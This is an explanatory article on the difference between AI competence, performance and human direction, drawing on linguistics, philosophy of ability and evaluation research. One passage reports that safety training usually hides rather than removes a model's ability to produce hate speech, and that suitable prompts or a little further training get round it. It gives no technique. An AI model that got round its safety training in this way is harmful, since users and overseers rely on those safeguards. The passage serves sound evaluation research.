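# AI Competence and Performance, and Why Capable Systems Still Need Human Direction

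## What is the difference between competence, performance and direction?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a system's competence is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it ever does it. Many writers call this "capability". Its performance is what it does on a given occasion, measured against the standard of the task. Direction is everything that determines which task the system works on and what counts as success: the instructions it gets, judgments of its results, and any change of task along the way.

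Suppose a firm needs an English translation of a German lease. It uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is well able to translate legal German. An employee pastes in the lease with the words "put this into English". German law distinguishes the *Eigentümer* of a flat, who owns it, from the *Besitzer*, who has possession of it, as a tenant does, but in everyday speech people use both words for "owner". The model returns fluent English in which the tenant owns the flat. When a colleague tries again and explains that English solicitors will rely on the text and that each legal term must keep its legal sense, the same model gets the clause right. A second lease in the same folder stays in German because nobody has mentioned it to the model.

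The colleague's attempt shows that the model can translate a lease, which is a finding about competence. The poor translation it gave the employee is a finding about performance. The untouched lease in the folder is a matter of direction, because the model has the ability and has made no mistake, but nobody has asked it to translate that lease. A model without legal German would need more training, the poor draft needed a better request, and somebody has to ask for the untouched lease to be translated.

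A system can have any level of skill and still lack direction. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer and AI theorist Eric Drexler (2018) imagines a translation system with vast knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, because such knowledge improves translation. Drexler argues that the system would still be a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, not an agent. A system that fits this description would do nothing between requests.

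### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic training is in predicting text, and most current models learn by predicting the next word, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains. Given a sequence of words, the network outputs a probability for each word that might follow, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, a program picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats.

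A base model has had only this training, so it continues text. Given the German lease, it may well add another clause in German, since that is what usually follows such a passage. It can have all the knowledge needed to translate the lease and still not do so unless someone arranges the text to make an English version the likely continuation, for instance by putting two finished translations before the lease.

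Post-training is the later stage of training that makes a model follow requests and behave as its developers intend. Developers give the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. After post-training, a model told to "translate this lease" responds with a translation.

The prompt is the text the model receives as input. It contains what the user typed and often standing instructions from a developer that the user never sees, such as an order to discuss only one bank's products.

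By itself, a model turns text into text. A scaffold is the software around it that calls the model, gives it tools and memory, and determines when the run ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software a "harness" and describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. An agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it take a series of actions towards a task, with the result of each action feeding into the next. Given the lease, an agent might look up *Besitzer* in a legal dictionary, draft the English, compare the draft with the original and save the file.

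Scaffolds make competence harder to attribute, because the whole system can have an ability that the bare model lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, where language models failed to coordinate until explicit reasoning and checking steps brought them to a reasonable level of play. Anyone who says that a model cannot play Hanabi therefore has to specify whether they tested the bare model or the whole system.

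### A distinction from linguistics

The terms competence and performance come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". For Chomsky, linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by distraction, slips or limited memory. Real speech reflects that knowledge imperfectly because it is full of false starts and changes of plan.

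One of Chomsky's examples is "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up". It follows the same rules of English as "I called him up", but readers stumble over it because eleven words separate "called" from "up". The sentence is easier to read with "up" right after "called". Sentences are even harder to read when a clause sits inside another of the same type, as in "The key that the guard that the dog bit dropped opens the gate." Any English speaker can work out on paper that the dog bit the guard, the guard dropped the key, and the key opens the gate. Chomsky calls such a sentence grammatical, which is a matter of competence, but hardly acceptable, which is a matter of performance.

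Limited memory explains much of the difference. A reader can follow "the cat that caught the rat that stole the cheese" however long it continues, because each clause ends before the next begins. When clauses are nested, the reader has to remember each unfinished clause while reading the one inside it. Chomsky also suspected that nesting a clause inside another of the same kind is harder to follow than other nesting, and tentatively suggested that this is because the mind cannot easily start a procedure of analysis while it is already running the same one. If that is right, the pattern of people's failures is evidence of how the mind works, which is distinct from what people know about their language.

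Nobody observes competence directly. Linguists have to infer the rules from what people say and from their judgements about sentences, and a child learning to talk faces much the same problem. Linguists cannot simply ask speakers for the rules, because speakers are unaware of most of them and their accounts may be wrong.

"Competence" and "performance" have changed meaning in AI. Chomsky used "competence" to mean knowledge of a language, but it now covers any ability, from translating to writing software. In machine learning, "performance" usually means a test score, as when a developer reports that a model's performance on a coding test has risen to 85%. Such a score summarizes many separate performances under one choice of prompts, one answer format and one marking rule. It may change with different prompts even if the model's weights stay the same. The score is evidence of competence,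 sometimes very good evidence, but people make mistakes when they treat it as competence itself.

Chomsky's pair has no place for direction. A linguist hardly needs one, because people talk without anyone setting them to it.

### Inferring ability from behaviour

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned for a decade that people overestimate machines. In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), he uses chess as an example. Programs on ordinary laptops outrank every human player who has ever lived, and the programs of that time won by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Such a program could give no reason for a move except that it led to positions where the opponent had worse options. It could not explain to a beginner why a certain type of move tends to be good, which a far weaker human player can do.

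Brooks explained the mistake more fully two years later in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, published in MIT Technology Review. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, listeners rightly assume that the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play. The image-labelling programs of 2017 produced the same caption but could not answer any questions. Listeners who assumed that the programs had this broader knowledge were applying a rule of thumb that works for people, because human abilities occur in familiar combinations.

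The example is dated, since current models that take pictures and text together answer the Frisbee questions easily. The rule of thumb is still unsafe, because a model's abilities can combine in unfamiliar ways. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work by Mancoridis and others (2025) in which models correctly defined a concept, such as an ABAB rhyme scheme, and then made mistakes in applying it that no person who could define it would make.

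People also overrate machines because, as *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* argues, most successful AI products have a person somewhere in the process who makes up for their faults. Users of a search engine pick the useful result from the list and forget that they did any of the work. Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* describes another case. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a check first. Brooks takes this to mean that a person looks at the camera images and tells the car what to do. The outage caused so many requests at once that the answers came late. Before then, passengers could easily credit the car alone for what it and the control room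 did together.

However, Brooks can be accused of the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that a machine lacks an ability because it failed. The *Three Laws* also claim that language models cannot reason at all, and later models have shown this to be wrong. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) gives the most careful treatment of the mistake of inferring inability from failure in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

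Firestone starts from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys with no sign of concern, as if they did not know that things fall. But when researchers showed them objects floating in mid-air, they stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface. The babies had some grasp of gravity, but poor control of their hands had hidden it. The same method can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never talk, but their vocal tract might be the reason, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. Nim picked up some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the vocal tract, it became much more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

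Firestone thinks machines deserve the same treatment, through "species-fair" comparisons with humans. Sometimes this means putting human limits on the machine. Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition network label a cat as a dog, and many researchers took this as proof that networks and people process images in completely different ways. Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the human retina in front of several networks and searched for changes that would still fool them. The altered cats now had doglike features that people could see, and people who saw the pictures only briefly mistook the cats for dogs.

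Experimenters can also give people the machine's limits. Networks confidently label some patterns that look like meaningless noise to people, calling one a "crossword puzzle", for example. But a network can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "grey bars on a swirly background". Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, and their choices matched the network's more often than chance. In other cases, people and machines each need their own version of the task. Human recognition drops sharply once a cropped piece of a picture shrinks below a certain size, whereas machine recognition seemed to decline gradually. Funke and colleagues then tested networks on pieces chosen to suit networks instead of people, and found the same sharp drop.

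Some gaps remain even after accounting for limits on performance. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to say whether two shapes were the same or different, a task people find trivial, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Neither sharper eyesight nor a restricted list of labels could explain the result, so Firestone accepted it as a real difference in competence, at least for networks of that design.

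Firestone wrote about vision, but researchers have carried the argument over to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* includes it among the recommendations for testing AI against people. Van Duijn and colleagues apply it to the false-belief test, which asks where a character will look for an object that someone moved while the character was away. A base model may be unable to reply in the required format and yet give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparisons are often lopsided as well, with instructions, practice rounds and attention checks for the human participants and none for the model. (Why models fall short of what they can do is a large subject of its own.)

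Millière is more doubtful that Chomsky's distinction fits. A person's slips come from temporary conditions, which an experimenter can remove to let the competence show again, whereas a badly designed test of a model is a fault in the test. Millière finds a closer parallel inside the network. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) looked at cases where a language model failed to match a verb to its subject. They adjusted the internal activity that encoded singular or plural towards the correct value, and the model's accuracy improved. The model evidently had part of the machinery for getting the verb right, even though its behaviour had not shown it in those cases. This is about as close as anyone has come to showing a gap between competence and performance in a machine, though how much is needed before we can say that a model "can" do something is a harder question.

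### Dividing up intelligence

In everyday speech, people use "intelligence" without distinguishing competence, performance and direction. Two attempts to separate the word's meanings are useful because each leaves room for direction.

Drexler observes that people call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. The child may do nothing especially well, and the expert could in principle lose the ability to learn but keep the skill. Drexler's later essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* cites anterograde amnesia, which stops people from forming new memories, as a real case close to this. Learning and skill nearly always go together in people, but AI development normally separates them, because developers train a model first and put it to use afterwards.

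The line between learning a skill and using it is less clear than when Drexler drew it. Van Duijn and colleagues note a growing role for learning while a model is in use, and an agent that keeps notes on its past attempts can do better next time with its weights unchanged. But someone still has to choose what a system learns and what its skills are used for. Drexler stressed the first choice, doubting that it made sense to speak of one system learning about everything, from organic chemistry to ancient Greek and robot tennis, under one objective. Language models have since weakened that objection, because the single objective of predicting text has taught them both chemistry and Greek, though not robot tennis. That objective has not given them a task, and a base model will continue a chemistry textbook or a Greek chorus equally readily, depending on which one it receives.

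This is why Drexler describes intelligence as a resource, not an entity, and ends the essay by asking what people should do with AI rather than what it will do with them. The claim that powerful systems will remain a resource is a separate one, and is part of his wider proposal for organising AI as a set of services.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a well-known definition of intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this definition combines understanding how to perform a task with being motivated to apply that understanding to do it well. He uses "intelligence" only for the understanding and treats motivation separately. For example, a gifted pupil who hands in a blank exam paper has the understanding but lacks the motivation.

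It can be hard for an observer to tell whether a system lacks competence or has a different aim. A program that loses at chess may be unable to win, or it may be playing to lose. A very weak player's moves look much the same whatever the player is aiming at, so an observer can see an aim in the behaviour only if the player has some skill.

Ngo's concept of motivation is also narrower than direction, because motivation is internal to the system, while direction includes what other people supply from outside. A human translator who finds the second lease in the folder may start on it unasked, because the translator wants to keep the job and knows the firm's purpose. Post-training has given the model a strong tendency to follow prompts, but that tendency won't lead it to translate a lease that no prompt has mentioned. When someone does request a translation, the tendency doesn't determine whether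 the English should satisfy a solicitor or only give the reader the gist.

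## When can a model be said to be able to do something?

Developers, regulators and customers often claim that a model can do something, and they back the claim with tests. Yet van Duijn and colleagues warn that a single success or failure does not show whether a model has a capacity. Testers therefore need an account of what an ability is before they can decide which successes and failures to count. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a detailed account for AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapting an old analysis of human abilities.

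Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Before testing him, a tester has to decide what would count as telling them apart. The tester could hand Kevin some vases and compare his verdicts with what experts already know, or ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. Yuan dynasty vases would be a poor choice unless they were very like Ming ones. Testing whether a model can tell a favourable film review from a hostile one requires the same decision, and the test ought to include plenty of reviews of romantic comedies if the model will mostly be used on those.

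A benchmark fixes one such decision as a set of questions and a scoring rule. Benchmarks can't define what an ability is, because most abilities don't have one. For example, nobody is likely to write a benchmark for organising a particular person's calendar.

### Luck, bad light and memory

Suppose the tester has chosen well. The crudest test is to ask the model one question under one set of conditions and conclude that it has the ability only if the answer is right. For Kevin, this means judging a single vase, which someone who knows nothing about porcelain could get right by tossing a coin.

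Harding and Sharadin make the point more starkly with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each word at random, with every word in its vocabulary equally likely. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving any answer that a real language model gives, so in some possible run it passes the crude test for law, chemistry or anything else. Yet UNIFORM can do very little. An ability therefore requires reliable success over a range of suitable questions, which is why one hand-picked brilliant answer is weaker evidence than a good score on many questions. How reliable the model must be depends on the ability. A program that gets one lease in fifty right can't translate leases, but a developer worried about hate speech may care whether the model produces it in any situation at all.

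Testing someone on a hundred vases accounts for luck but not for the conditions of the test. A genuine expert will misjudge vases in a dim room or when he is distracted, but he is still an expert. This is Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, and the two philosophers require any account of ability to respect it. For a language model, the conditions include the wording of the prompt, the rule for choosing a word from the model's probabilities, and even the way the software divides text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes.

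These demands suggest a simple definition, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use something like this definition, but they themselves reject it because reliable success can still be a coincidence.

Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, labels included. That shows a good memory for vases and gives no hint of whether he could spot a new forgery. Or he might be sorting the vases by wear, in a batch where the battered ones happen to be the fakes. (If wear gave the right answer for every vase there is, the trick would simply be a way of detecting forgeries. It is a coincidence only because the two can come apart.)

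If a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies with 57, the answer is correct, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the sum, and the model happens to output 57.

Researchers have found real models in much the same position. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and others (2019) on BERT, an early Google language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success could be explained by crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premise. By that rule, "the lawyer slept" follows from "the nurse beside the lawyer slept". When the researchers wrote examples on which the rules give the wrong answer, BERT's results fell. Memorisation is harder to detect because the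 developers of commercial models keep their training data private. While testing GPT-4's grasp of cause and effect, Kıcıman and others (2023) found that it had largely memorised one of the datasets, a collection of cause-and-effect pairs from Tübingen.

Tests of moral judgement raise the same worry. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the difference between giving morally acceptable answers and giving them for appropriate reasons. It cites the "facsimile problem" described by Haas and others (2026), in which a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A high score for acceptable answers could come from such imitation, just as a high score on familiar vases could come from memory.

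### What the model would do if it tried

Philosophers have long used conditional statements to explain human abilities. David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power of acting or not acting "according to the determinations of the will". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the modern version, the conditional analysis, in which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. This analysis handles coincidental success. If Kevin is only sorting vases by wear, he isn't trying to detect forgeries, so his good score doesn't show that he can detect them.

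Applying the idea of "trying" to a model requires a definition that does not assume the model has a will. Harding and Sharadin say a model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions in which it reliably succeeds, across questions, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying" for short, and attach no importance to whether it deserves the name.

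A good explanation predicts what would have happened had things been different, and testers can check those predictions. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

A model might answer 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, because it was instructed to output 57, or because it picks random numbers between 50 and 60. If a tester changes 23 to 24, a model that is adding should change its answer. If the tester only rewords the original question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", it should still answer 57. A model instructed to output 57 fails this test because it gives the same answer when the numbers change, and a model that picks at random fails because its answer usually changes when only the wording does. The tester can also change the number in the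 instruction to 61. If the model is only repeating that number, it should answer 61.

A model can be trying to add even when its answers are wrong, as when it gives 58 for both wordings of 23 + 34 and 59 once 23 becomes 24. When the tester changes the numbers, the sum has to change too, because even a model that adds perfectly will give 57 for both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33.

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) had already used a similar idea for language. A competent speaker chooses the verb form in "the chicken crosses the road" and "the chickens cross the road" based on grammatical number, not on irrelevant features of the sentence.

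To evaluate a model fully, testers ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not directed at the task, and see how often the rest are right. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under any one set of conditions. But if this definition is read as a bare if-then statement, a model that never tries would also meet it, because no attempts would be left to fail. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions.

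They acknowledge other limits. For some tasks, such as translation, there may be no irrelevant changes, because any change to the wording can matter. Behaviour also can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. Understanding a language and being sensitive only to which words occur together may be one such pair. Researchers may have to look inside the model to tell such abilities apart.

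Under this definition, a model has an ability if it would succeed at a task when its output is directed at that task. Having the ability doesn't cause the output to be directed there. The model that left the second German lease untouched was able to translate it all along. A more capable model would succeed at more tasks, or succeed more reliably, but neither improvement determines which task it works on. This doesn't imply that a person has to choose the task, because the definition doesn't specify what directs the output. A system that set itself to translate every lease it found would also meet the definition.

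The distinction helps to explain what prompts and training do. Putting worked examples before a question helps partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes the attempt more likely to succeed. Post-training on people's preferences makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech, but Harding and Sharadin argue that the model usually keeps the ability, because the training changes the weights only slightly, a little further training undoes it, and suitable prompts get round it. They recommend measuring how often a model tries as well as whether it can succeed.

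### Rival definitions

The definition that asks only for some conditions of reliable success has a respectable history in the study of the word "can". *Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simpler definition, on which people are able to do something if it is possible that they will succeed. Susie, an ordinary five-year-old, is about to throw a dart. Nothing about her arm or the room rules out a bullseye, and she has hit one once before, but few people would readily agree that she is able to hit the bullseye on this throw. Requiring that success be likely doesn't help, because people are able to do many things they almost certainly won't do. Sylvia, a professor in the middle of a talk, is able to take off her shoes and leave the room. Both cases fit a conditional definition, on which people are able to do something if they would succeed if they tried.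 Sylvia would leave if she tried, and Susie very probably wouldn't hit the bullseye if she tried.

Requiring reliable success does not solve the problem for language models, because testers write the prompts. A tester could put the correct sum in each prompt, and the model would then get full marks in addition by copying. Because these conditions for reliable success exist, the simple definition credits the model with addition and every other ability whose answers someone can write down. Harding and Sharadin can reply that copying explains the output better than adding does, but a tester has to check for copying. If the tester updates the answer in the prompt whenever the numbers change, a copying model will pass both parts of the behavioural test. A prompt containing a wrong sum would expose the copying.

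A more exact proposal treats an ability as success over a domain. For example, a model can add over the domain of two-digit integers if its outputs match the true sums throughout that domain. This definition specifies where the ability stops, but leaves out how the model gets its answers. If Kevin has memorised an auctioneer's entire stock, he can detect forgeries over the domain of that stock. Harding and Sharadin also accept this description, provided it isn't confused with a general ability to detect forgeries. The auctioneer could sensibly employ Kevin to check the existing stock, but couldn't rely on him to judge an unfamiliar vase.

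Another approach is to look for abilities inside the network. On this view, a model can add if it contains a circuit (a small part of the network) that performs addition, whether or not the circuit is active at the time. This would explain how a model keeps an ability it isn't using, and it would help people who worry that safety training has only hidden some abilities. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, doubts that this approach can yet cover the abilities people most want to know about. Researchers have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but the evidence for anything as broad as reasoning is fragmentary. A circuit can still be good evidence under the conditional analysis, since it may settle whether a model was adding or doing something else.

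Freiesleben prefers to define an ability by its relations to other abilities, an idea from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955). In a leading theory of human intelligence, reasoning is linked to working memory, processing speed, and narrow tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores relate to scores on other tests as the theory predicts. Freiesleben would begin with the human theory because people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense. Freiesleben accepts, however, that the links may be different in models. This approach gives more guidance than Harding and Sharadin's on what "reasoning" should mean, but less on how to tell whether a particular right answer was a coincidence.

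Statisticians who design tests for people usually treat ability as a hidden quantity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard formula for the chance of success on a question:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always increases it. With *a* set to 1, a test-taker whose ability is two points above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time.

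Tendencies, which the researchers call propensities, differ from abilities because a system can have too much or too little of one. For example, a system that has to pick the pot with more money might have a liking for red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight liking is enough to make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong liking will. The system can count correctly in both cases. The researchers gave each question a range of suitable propensity instead of a single threshold. They pushed models from six families towards and away from tendencies such as risk aversion, and found that ability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone. The result supports measuring what a system tends to do separately from what it can do, although a liking for red is different from failing to attempt the task.

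Ability can also be defined as a list of skills. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes a model of this kind in which the question 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and one who lacks at least one of them answers correctly with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. The model accounts for Kevin's bad lighting through s and his luck through g, but it can't account for his memory, because a memorised answer looks the same as mastery.

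### Could it try?

Conditional analyses of human ability have had critics since the 1950s. A well-known objection from J. L. Austin concerns a good golfer who misses a short putt. The golfer tried and failed, so it seems false that the golfer would succeed on trying, yet the putt was surely within the golfer's ability. The usual reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, separates general from specific ability. A trained tennis player miles from any court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do it there and then. Harding and Sharadin are concerned with general abilities and require only reliable success, so one missed putt or one wrong sum does not count against their account.

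Keith Lehrer raised a more serious objection in 1968. In his example, a person has such a horror of red sweets, perhaps because the sweets look like drops of blood, that they cannot bring themselves to touch one. The conditional is true, because the person would take a red sweet if they chose to, but they are still unable to take one. The counterpart in AI is a model whose post-training worked so perfectly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Harding and Sharadin accept that people would want to say the training had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried.

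Mandelkern and two co-authors proposed a repair in 2017. On their account, a person can do something if trying some action practically available to them would result in their doing it. The action they try may differ from the thing they do. In one of Mandelkern's examples, Mirabel is an excellent darts player who unknowingly sees left and right reversed, and she can hit the left side of the board by aiming at the right. Neither Lehrer's character nor the perfectly trained model has a suitable action available.

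This repair depends on what "available" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it does not explain why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's character. The gap matters because trying is itself doing something, so asking whether a person can try is close to repeating the original question.

Harding and Sharadin suggest that the more probability a language model assigns to text that would carry out an action, the more available that action is to the model. Researchers with enough access can estimate these probabilities. But a low probability doesn't always mean that an action is unavailable. Sylvia is able to leave her own talk even though she is unlikely to. A fire alarm would make her likely to leave, and an unusual prompt may likewise make an improbable output likely. Confidence that a model can't do something therefore depends on how hard people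 have searched for such a prompt. If they find one that works only in very particular circumstances, the model has what the philosopher Simon Kittle calls a local ability, as opposed to a global one that holds across many circumstances.

Mandelkern also challenges the view that lucky success doesn't show ability. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws and has an even chance of throwing at three o'clock. The chance that she hits it at three is one in two thousand. But Mandelkern argues that if we ask how likely she is to be *able* to hit it then, the natural answer is one in a thousand, her chance of success if she tries. If ability required control over the result, the answer would be zero.

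Mandelkern disagrees with Harding and Sharadin less than it seems. Mandelkern's argument is about a single throw, and Mandelkern agrees that one lucky hit does not mean Susie can hit bullseyes in general. The claims people make about models are of this general type. The two cases also differ because Susie was trying to hit the bullseye, while the model instructed to output 57 was not trying to add.

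Some philosophers would object to saying that a model has abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word for agents, so a glass is disposed to break but has no ability to break. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents. They point out that people also say a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture. Instead of requiring that a model try to do something, they require only that a certain explanation of its output be the best one.

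### The model or the whole system?

A claim about ability must also specify what has the ability. Harding and Sharadin count only the network as the model, and identify it by its architecture and weights. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the program that divides text into tokens, the developer's hidden instructions, any filters and any tools. They defend this as a useful convention, since it makes sense to treat a feature as part of the model if testers hold it fixed in every test of that model, and as background if they vary it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adopt the same split in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, where they ask evaluators to record the system's version and architecture separately from its settings, tools, computing budget and means of access.

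The convention gives a sensible result for content filters. If a filter stops every piece of hate speech before a user sees it, the model and filter together can't produce hate speech for the user, but the model itself still has the general ability to produce it. Similarly, a person who can't break a particular vase because it is wrapped in thick bubble wrap still has the general ability to break a vase.

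The definition is less convincing when applied to tools. Suppose a scaffold includes a calculator, and with it the model multiplies long numbers without error. If the calculator is only a background condition, then the model reliably succeeds at multiplying when it tries under those conditions, so by the definition the bare model seems able to do long multiplication. Harding and Sharadin say that an especially complex scaffold changes the architecture and so creates a new model, but they don't say how complex it must be, and a single calculator adds little complexity.

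*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a reason to attribute some abilities only to the combination of a model and its tools. Two components can together produce an ability that neither has alone, and a diagram with arrows from one ability to another cannot represent this. The language models that played Hanabi reasonably well only with added reasoning and checking steps seem to be an example. A buyer is best served by a claim about the weights and tools together. For someone worried about users swapping the tools, the range of things the same weights can do in different scaffolds matters more.

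On Harding and Sharadin's account, further training also creates a new model, since it changes the weights. But if very little training brings out an ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. Testers can therefore train a model a little instead of searching at length for the right prompt.

People can be part of the combination too. *Safety is Non-Compositional* includes processes with human help among its possible components, and Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do by using it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with a model that could not create it by itself. Testing only the model or only the programmers would miss this.

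## Why do models do less than they are able to?

In the lease example, a model that could translate well produced a poor translation because the request was vague. A vague request is one of many things that can lower a model's performance without reducing its competence. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) calls these auxiliary factors, because they lie outside the ability being tested. They affect people and animals too. A student who knows the subject can fail an exam because of nerves, and an animal that recognises itself in a mirror may still ignore a mark on its face because the mark doesn't bother it.

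Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three auxiliary factors that can keep a language model from showing an ability it has. The test may require something unrelated to that ability, the model may have too little computation available when it answers, or one mechanism in the network may interfere with another.

### Demands unrelated to the ability

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model knows that "every child" takes a singular verb. The obvious test is to show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is the better English sentence. To pass, the model has to know the grammar, but it also has to interpret the question, keep track of which number belongs to which sentence and reply with a digit.

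The researcher can also test the model without asking it a question, by multiplying its next-word probabilities along a sentence to get the probability of the whole sentence. If "Every child has studied" is more probable than the version that breaks the rule, the model is sensitive to the rule.

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared reading a model's probabilities for sentences with asking the model about them. They tested six models, three sizes of Flan-T5 and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 735 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and 395 pairs in which only one ending made sense, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". With few exceptions, reading the probabilities gave better scores than any of three ways of asking. The less the wording of a question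 resembled plain continuation of a sentence, the less the answers agreed with the model's probabilities.

Other researchers had already used models' answers to questions like these to draw sweeping conclusions about what models lack. Hu and Levy's results mean that a wrong answer in words doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability being tested. But outsiders often can only ask the model questions. For example, OpenAI stopped letting users read arbitrary word probabilities from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

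Extra demands can also make comparisons between models and people unfair. Lakretz and others (2022) tested both on nested sentences like the one about the key, the guard and the dog, in which a verb has to agree with a subject several words back. People did better, but they had received instructions, practice and feedback beforehand, while the models had received no preparation. Millière and Rathkopf describe how Andrew Lampinen (2023) repeated the comparison with a few solved examples in the models' prompt, to match the help the people had received. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced. The examples could have taught the models the rule, but practice could have done the same for the people, so the original comparison was unequal either way.

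It can be hard to tell whether a demand is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and others (2023) found that models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles, such as working out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then shuffled the alphabet, found that the models' scores dropped, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models do badly without a tool. People have to count too, but they can look back at the alphabet, so counting barely slows them down. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the answer depends on whether the failure comes from the parts of the network that solve the ordinary puzzles or from some other part.

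### Too little computation

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) indicates that a model that has to answer immediately can't solve many problems that require sequential steps. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more rounds of computation and lets later steps build on earlier ones. Developers now train models to reason like this before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning the model does.

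Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on a very simple task. Each prompt describes a line of 4 to 1,024 people through facts in random order, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 got 77.1% of the questions right, where guessing would give 50%. With low reasoning effort it got 97.7%, and with high effort 99.9%. The weights and prompts were the same throughout, so testing the model only with reasoning off would have badly underrated it.

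Written reasoning adds both text and computation, but extra computation can improve a model's answer on its own. An experimental model built by Geiping and others (2025) repeats the same internal stage before choosing a word, and the researcher sets the number of repetitions. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a sentence about someone who makes small lamps by putting glow sticks in jars. The person has to get larger jars because something is too big, and the model has to fill in what that is. After a few repetitions, the model gives the higher probability to "jars". After more repetitions, with no text written in between, it gives the higher probability to "glow sticks", which is correct.

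### Interference inside the network

The evidence for interference comes from networks trained only on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Nanda and others (2022) found that a network first memorised the sums in its training data and then formed a method that works for any sum. For a while it still did badly on new sums because the memorised answers interfered with the method. Its scores improved once further training had removed those answers.

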